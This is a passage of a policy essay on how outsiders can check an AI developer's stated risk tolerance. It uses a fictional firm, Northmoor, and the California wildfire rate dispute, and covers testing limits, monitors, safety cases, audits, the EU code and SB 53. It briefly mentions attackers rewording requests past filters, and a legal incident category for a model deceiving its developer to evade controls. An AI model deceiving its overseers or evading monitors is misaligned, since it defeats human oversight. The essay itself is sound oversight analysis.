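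TURN also cites the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. But his theorem applies equally to elections, so TURN's argument would count against those too. The theorem is also less of a problem when the choice is a single number, such as a risk limit. If each person has a preferred limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it, a majority will prefer the median preferred limit to any alternative.

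TURN's practical objection is stronger. The staff's curves would require complicated calculations, and the utilities could dominate that work because they have more experts and would know how each curve affected their profits. If the Commission wants a standard anyway, TURN thinks the Commission's staff should write the first proposal.

TURN would rather limit spending. In 2025 the Commission ordered utilities to show which measures would reduce risk most at 85%, 90%, 95% and 100% of the spending they propose. But the utility chooses the starting figure, so if it asks for 20% more than it needs, even the 85% budget gives it 2% more than it needs. TURN therefore wants the Commission to set the starting figure. The Public Advocates Office would use the four budgets to define risk tolerance, since each leaves a different amount of risk.

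A budget makes the trade-off visible, but it can't show that the remaining risk is acceptable, because an affordable plan might still leave one town in serious danger. Partly for that reason, the Mussey Grade Road Alliance, whose area lost two-thirds of its homes in a 2003 wildfire, wants the Commission to set a tolerance. It agrees with TURN that utilities benefit from a tolerance near zero, but sees a standard as a way to control their spending. It would consider separately the people most exposed to fire and those least able to pay.

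The Alliance also suggests comparing the risk from fires caused by utilities with the risk from other wildfires. Utilities cause fewer than 10% of California's wildfires, but those fires have historically caused most of the deaths and property losses. If safety measures made the risk from utility fires much smaller than the risk from the others, that might indicate that the remaining risk was tolerable.

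### What carries over to AI developers

An AI developer has no rate base, so if Northmoor spends another $5 million a year on safeguards, no regulator guarantees that it will get the money back with a profit. Customers can also leave if it raises its prices. It therefore usually has a financial incentive to accept more risk.

But Northmoor could still profit from a stricter tolerance. If a government made Northmoor's safeguards compulsory for every developer, smaller competitors might be unable to afford them. Northmoor might also cite safety when it restricts a model to its best-paying customers. In its checklist, SaferAI asks developers to justify only a looser tolerance, but the Californian dispute is a good reason to ask them to justify either choice and say who would gain from it.

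Affordability is a weaker reason for accepting risk in AI than in electricity. Californians can't easily do without electricity, and the customers who pay for safer power lines include many of the people at risk. Most of the people whom Northmoor's models could kill are not its customers, so a cheaper service wouldn't compensate them. The case for limiting safety spending is also weaker for AI. Spending limits on utilities protect customers from a monopoly that passes on its costs, whereas a limit on Northmoor's safety budget would mainly protect its shareholders.

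The rule on risk scaling doesn't depend on price regulation. Northmoor could publish its ratio with and without the multiplier that gives disasters extra weight, to show readers that the case for stricter safeguards rests on it. It should also choose the multiplier for reasons that apply to the people at risk, rather than borrow one from investors.

Northmoor would also have to explain who pays when a risk that everyone knew about and accepted causes harm, as the Alliance wants every Californian proposal to do. A utility may ask its customers to cover the cost on the grounds that the regulator approved the risk. Northmoor has no regulator to share the responsibility, so publishing its risk tolerance would not give it a similar claim on anyone else's money.

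## How can outsiders check a company's justification?

California's utility regulator can order a company to hand over the notes behind a report. Most people who want to check an AI developer's reasoning have only what the developer chooses to publish. Suppose that Northmoor, the fictional developer, publishes a file to justify its tolerance, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people. It makes four claims:

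- The tolerance is stricter than the norm in other industries.
- A cost-benefit analysis supports it.
- Northmoor consulted the public about it.
- The actual risk from Northmoor's models stays within it.

Any of these claims could be false while the others are true, so a reviewer has to check each one separately. Some of the evidence can be public, some is visible only to an auditor with access to the company's records and models, and some doesn't exist yet.

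### Is the comparison with other industries fair?

A reader needs to know which event the limit covers, over what period, for which models and with how many people exposed. The reader also needs the unit, source and legal status of the norm the company compares it with. For example, Northmoor claims to be 1,000 times stricter than the British standard. A reader with these details can see that it used the level for risk to one person, and calculate that its tolerance is ten times too loose under the criterion for large accidents.

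An auditor could find out whether Northmoor knew this by checking its drafts and spreadsheets, which would show whether staff calculated the less favourable result and left it out. Nobody can verify that a particular norm is the correct one for AI, because that is a judgement about which dangers are alike. A company can only give its reasons and let others dispute them.

A company might also choose its norm after seeing how much risk its model carries. Suppose that Northmoor did the following:

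1. In January it published a framework that named the British criterion for large accidents, which would allow 1 in 100,000 a year for its event.
2. In March its staff estimated the residual risk of a new model at 1 in 10,000 a year.
3. In April it published a second version, which named the British level for individual risk instead.
4. In May it released the model.

Outsiders can detect the switch without special access if both versions stay online with their dates and Northmoor publishes the date of its risk estimate. Some rules help with this. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to keep a dated changelog explaining how and why they changed their framework, and to approve the framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives a large developer that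 materially changes its framework 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The developer might be able to release a model in that time, before outsiders learn of the change.

The switch is harder to detect if Northmoor never published the January version. A company that wants to keep its framework private for a time can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the document. Once the company releases the document, anyone can recompute the code to check that the text is unchanged. But staff may have made a rough risk estimate before they chose the norm, so an auditor should also compare the document's date with the logs of the first tests.

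Even without dates, a norm for individual risk would look out of place beside a safety framework that deals with single large disasters.

### Can someone else reproduce the cost-benefit analysis?

Northmoor should publish the options it compared, its spreadsheet, and the source of every input. A reader who repeats the calculation will get the same net benefits, but this shows only that Northmoor's arithmetic is correct.

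Outsiders can learn more by changing one input at a time until the strictest tolerance comes out ahead of the present one. The table gives the values at which this happens. Two of the inputs come from Northmoor's model of biological attacks, in which two groups a year make a serious attempt, Northmoor's AI models give each group an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and safeguards remove 95% of that extra risk.

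| Assumption | Northmoor's figure | Tipping point | Who can check the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of preventing one death | $14.2 million | $55.6 million | Anyone, against government guidance |
| Extra yearly cost of the stricter safeguards | $5 million | $1.28 million | An auditor who sees the accounts |
| Share of the added risk that present safeguards miss | 5% | 20% | An auditor who can test them, in part |
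| Serious attempts a year | 2 | 8 | Intelligence agencies, in part |
| Deaths in the event | 1,000 | 3,900 | Nobody |

If eight groups a year made an attempt instead of two, the stricter safeguards would prevent 0.36 expected deaths a year, worth $5.1 million, at a cost of $5 million. That would reverse Northmoor's conclusion, and its actual risk would be 4 in 10,000, four times its tolerance. But Northmoor can't count groups it has never noticed, and intelligence agencies that know of some will rarely tell it. It can honestly claim only that its present tolerance is best if fewer than eight groups a year make an attempt.

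Costs are easier to settle. Suppose an auditor finds that $4 million of the $5 million pays for security staff whom Northmoor would employ anyway. The stricter safeguards then cost only an extra $1 million, and they pass with the same risk estimate. The auditor should also ask for the estimates that staff made before managers saw the result. If the company's own biologists expected five attempts a year and the published figure is two, readers should learn why the figures differ.

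### Was the consultation real?

If Northmoor publishes a full record of the consultation, outsiders can see what it asked the panel and how it replied. An auditor can compare that record with contracts and board minutes. A contract to deliver the model, signed before the panel reported, would suggest that Northmoor consulted too late to change its plans. The auditor could also interview a few panellists chosen at random and check whether the risk figures in their briefing matched the ones managers were using.

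Nobody can observe what Northmoor would have done without the panel. If the company's tolerance stayed at 1 in 10,000, the panel may have agreed with it or the company may have ignored the panel. If it moved from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the panel may have persuaded the company, or the company may have started with a loose figure so it could appear to give way. An internal draft dated before the consultation would expose that tactic.

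### Why testing cannot confirm a limit on rare events

Northmoor's claim that its actual risk is within its tolerance is the hardest to check. If an event has a probability p of happening in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large

By the statistical rule of three, Northmoor would need about 30,000 years without an event to confirm its limit. If one event occurred in that time, Northmoor would need about 47,000 years. Ten years without an event would rule out only a yearly risk above 26%, according to the exact formula.

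Combining the records of ten developers would provide 100 years of experience in a decade and lower the bound to about 3%. But that treats the ten companies as equally risky, and this year's models as no more dangerous than those of ten years ago.

Tests on a computer are much faster. Northmoor could send its filter 30,000 dangerous requests in a day, and if the filter blocked them all, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 1 in 10,000. But that rate is per request, and it holds only for requests like those in the test. An attacker can try many wordings, and if each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through, 1,000 attempts would give the attacker about a 10% chance of success.

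Real attackers also learn from refusals and share the methods that work. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes to the form of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. A test that used only one form of each request would not detect these switches.

### What fills the gap

A risk model like Northmoor's multiplies estimates for each step leading to a disaster. A critic can challenge each estimate, but the model covers only the disaster scenarios its builders thought of.

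Multiplying averages can also understate the risk when the attackers who gain the most from the AI model are also the best at getting past its safeguards. Suppose one of the two groups is incompetent, so the AI model adds nothing to its chances and the safeguards always stop it. The other group is skilled. The AI model adds 2 in 1,000 to its chances, and the group gets past the safeguards 10% of the time. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 5%, but the true combined risk is 2 in 10,000, twice Northmoor's figure.

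Many numbers in a risk model come from expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities. Some analysts first ask questions with known answers and give more weight to experts who do well on them. This guards against overconfidence, but an expert who judges ordinary laboratory failures well may be no better than others at judging an attack that nobody has attempted. The estimate also depends on how many steps the analyst divides the attack into. If experts tend to answer "about 50%" for any uncertain step, an attack split into five steps gets a probability of 1 in 32, and the same attack split into ten steps gets about 1 in 1,000. An auditor should check whether a different breakdown would change the estimate.

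Near misses, events that could have led to harm but didn't, are far more common than disasters, so they provide data sooner. Suppose Northmoor has a second monitor behind its filter, and in one year the monitor catches 40 users who got a dangerous answer past the filter. That count doesn't show how often the monitor works, because Northmoor learns of these users only when the monitor catches them. Its records would look the same if another 40 had got past both. A fall in recorded near misses could likewise mean that the system is safer or that the monitor is worse. Outside testers can help by sending in attempts of their own without warning and counting how many the monitor catches.

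The law covers near misses unevenly. Developers who sign the European code must reassess their framework after a near miss that suggests an unacceptable risk. Most categories of reportable incident in California require actual harm, such as death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

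A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts: the safety objective, the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the conditions under which they hold. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. The developer must show that it followed its own safety framework and also explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable, for instance why a model below a certain capability threshold is safe to release.

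In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at 1 in 10 million a year for an event that kills 1,000 or more people, which is 1,000 times stricter than Northmoor's limit. The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event. The evidence includes test results, reports by outside testers, and capability limits that the developer chose after consulting experts. The case allows for a year of improvements in the way people use the model, after which the developer must write a new case.

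None of that evidence includes a probability of attack. It could show that the model fails certain tests, but deriving a figure of 1 in 10 million from those results would require a risk model, with all the weaknesses such models have. A real safety case could have the same gap, and readers might miss it in a long and orderly document.

Safety cases spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that design rules alone did not make companies examine the whole system. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but that little empirical evidence exists either way. Some critics think they give false assurance because a good one is hard to write or review. A developer that sets out to prove its system safe may also collect mainly evidence that supports that conclusion. A reviewer can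 counter this by using the same evidence to argue that the system is dangerous, then checking which of the developer's arguments still hold.

According to research that Kierans and colleagues cite, Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures before the 2011 Fukushima disaster while practising "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. An auditor who looks only for completed documents would miss that. Kierans and colleagues want developers to record how they traded risks against other goals and why. Such a record would at least show an auditor which concerns the developer considered and dismissed.

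### Certification against a public failure rate

Levy and Perl's proposed certification scheme would be a more direct check. The public authority sets the acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. The developer tests the system on random samples from that range and calculates an upper bound on its true failure rate. The system passes only if that bound is no higher than the acceptable rate. Because the test requires only the system's outputs, another laboratory could repeat it without seeing how the system works inside. The developer would have to repeat the test after every material update.

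Their example is a car's emergency braking system that must recognise pedestrians:

1. The tester takes a photograph that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, with glare or a scratched lens, for example.
2. For each copy, the tester records how much confidence the system gives to its leading wrong answer.
3. If those scores follow a bell curve, the tester uses the curve to estimate how often the wrong answer would win.
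4. The tester repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

The bell curve lets the tester estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample, but relying on it there is also the method's main weakness. A failure rate of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the middle of the curve, where a sample of a few thousand has no data. Levy and Perl report that the method came within 1% of exact answers on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. An error of that size could be harmless when the failure rate is 5%, but this result doesn't show that the method can distinguish a rate of one in a billion from one in a million.

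The margin for sampling error also requires a very large sample. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. For a failure rate of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the inequality requires about 2.3 billion billion samples. Testing a million images a second, that would take about 73,000 years. If the tester counted failures and found none, 4.6 billion independent images would be enough, and testing them would take 77 minutes at the same speed. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and could cause safe systems to fail the test.

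The example also mixes units. The limit is one in a billion per hour of driving, but the test measures failures per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If each image had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of error, and every error counted as a failure, the hourly failure rate would be about 1 in 10,000.

For Northmoor, the greatest obstacle is that the method covers accidental failures but not malicious attacks, which are Northmoor's main danger. The method also works less well for language models. When researchers added random typing errors to text, the scores often didn't follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer held, although the estimates stayed close to the true rates. Having someone other than the company choose the limit is still valuable, because the company then can't adjust it to fit its test results.

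### What current rules let outsiders check

The European code comes closest to requiring developers to justify the level of risk they accept. A developer that signs it must "describe and justify" how it decides whether risks are acceptable, and explain why its criteria ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. For each model, it must also justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

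But a developer can meet these duties without stating a probability. It can define its criteria by what a model can do and express its risk estimates in words such as "moderate". The detailed justification goes to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the developer may remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

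The European Commission can now test these justifications. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and include recalls, access to models and requests for information. The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't listed.

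California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks but not to justify the level of risk those frameworks allow. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It sets numerical thresholds for severity but not for probability. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework, so a company of Northmoor's size might be exempt.

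| What outsiders want to check | European code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with other industries | No requirement | No requirement |
| Cost-benefit analysis | No requirement | No requirement |
| Public consultation | Developer describes whether and how outside input affects its decisions | No requirement |
| Actual risk | Estimates of probability and severity go to the AI Office | Developer publishes summaries of its risk assessments |

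SB 53 gives a published tolerance some legal force. If Northmoor were large enough for the requirement to apply and wrote its 1 in 10,000 limit into its framework, it would have to comply with that limit, whereas a company that had never published a limit would have none to comply with. Northmoor would also break the law if it misled the public about its compliance, unless its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If it announced that it was within its limit while its staff put the risk at 4 in 10,000, the law would protect certain employees who reported the violation to the state's attorney general.

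New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", so a court could have considered whether the risk itself was acceptable. Later amendments removed that ban and brought the act close to California's law. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. Audits can show whether a developer follows its framework, but an auditor who checks nothing else will pass a company whose framework allows very high risk, as long as the company follows it.

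Two California bills from 2025 concern the outsiders who check AI developers. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. This would have moved part of the judgement about acceptable risk from the developer to the certifier, though developers might have looked for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill, as introduced, would have required developers to justify their risk tolerance to the public.

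### Who pays the auditors, and what may they publish?

In the survey for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62% to 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would be effective, and 98% thought them technically feasible. However, an audit's usefulness depends heavily on its terms.

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to please it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In a two-year experiment there, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories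 then polluted less. AI developers could similarly pay into a fund and let a public body choose the auditor, although few people yet have the skills to test frontier models.

The European Commission's code gives outside evaluators fairly broad access to models. Developers must give them enough time and computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A developer may go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none who are qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. SB 53 is weaker because large developers need only summarise the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and they don't have to use any.

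An evaluator with access only to Northmoor's model can test whether its safeguards miss 5% of the risk, but can't find out whether they cost $5 million, which norms the staff considered or when the board made its decision. Checking the whole justification requires both a technical evaluator and an auditor who can read the company's accounts, drafts and minutes.

Under the European code, a developer may not retaliate against evaluators who publish findings about a released model, provided they follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Evaluators who test a model before release also keep control over publishing their findings, but they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The line between a finding and a secret may depend on their contract.

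An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months and can see models that it uses internally before any release. That would fill a gap, because Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. But an evaluator who shares an office with the developers, and depends on them for access, may come to share their outlook. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faces the same problem with the resident inspectors it stations at power plants. It employs them itself, moves them between sites and publishes inspection reports.

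If Northmoor paid its embedded evaluator and could veto publication, the evaluator could warn only the company. A better contract would let the evaluator publish a short statement each year on whether Northmoor provided everything the evaluator asked for, and whether the evidence supports Northmoor's claim that its risk is within 1 in 10,000. Northmoor could ask for time to remove details that would help an attacker, but could not ask the evaluator to change the conclusion. If Northmoor ended the contract early, the evaluator should be free to announce that and explain why.
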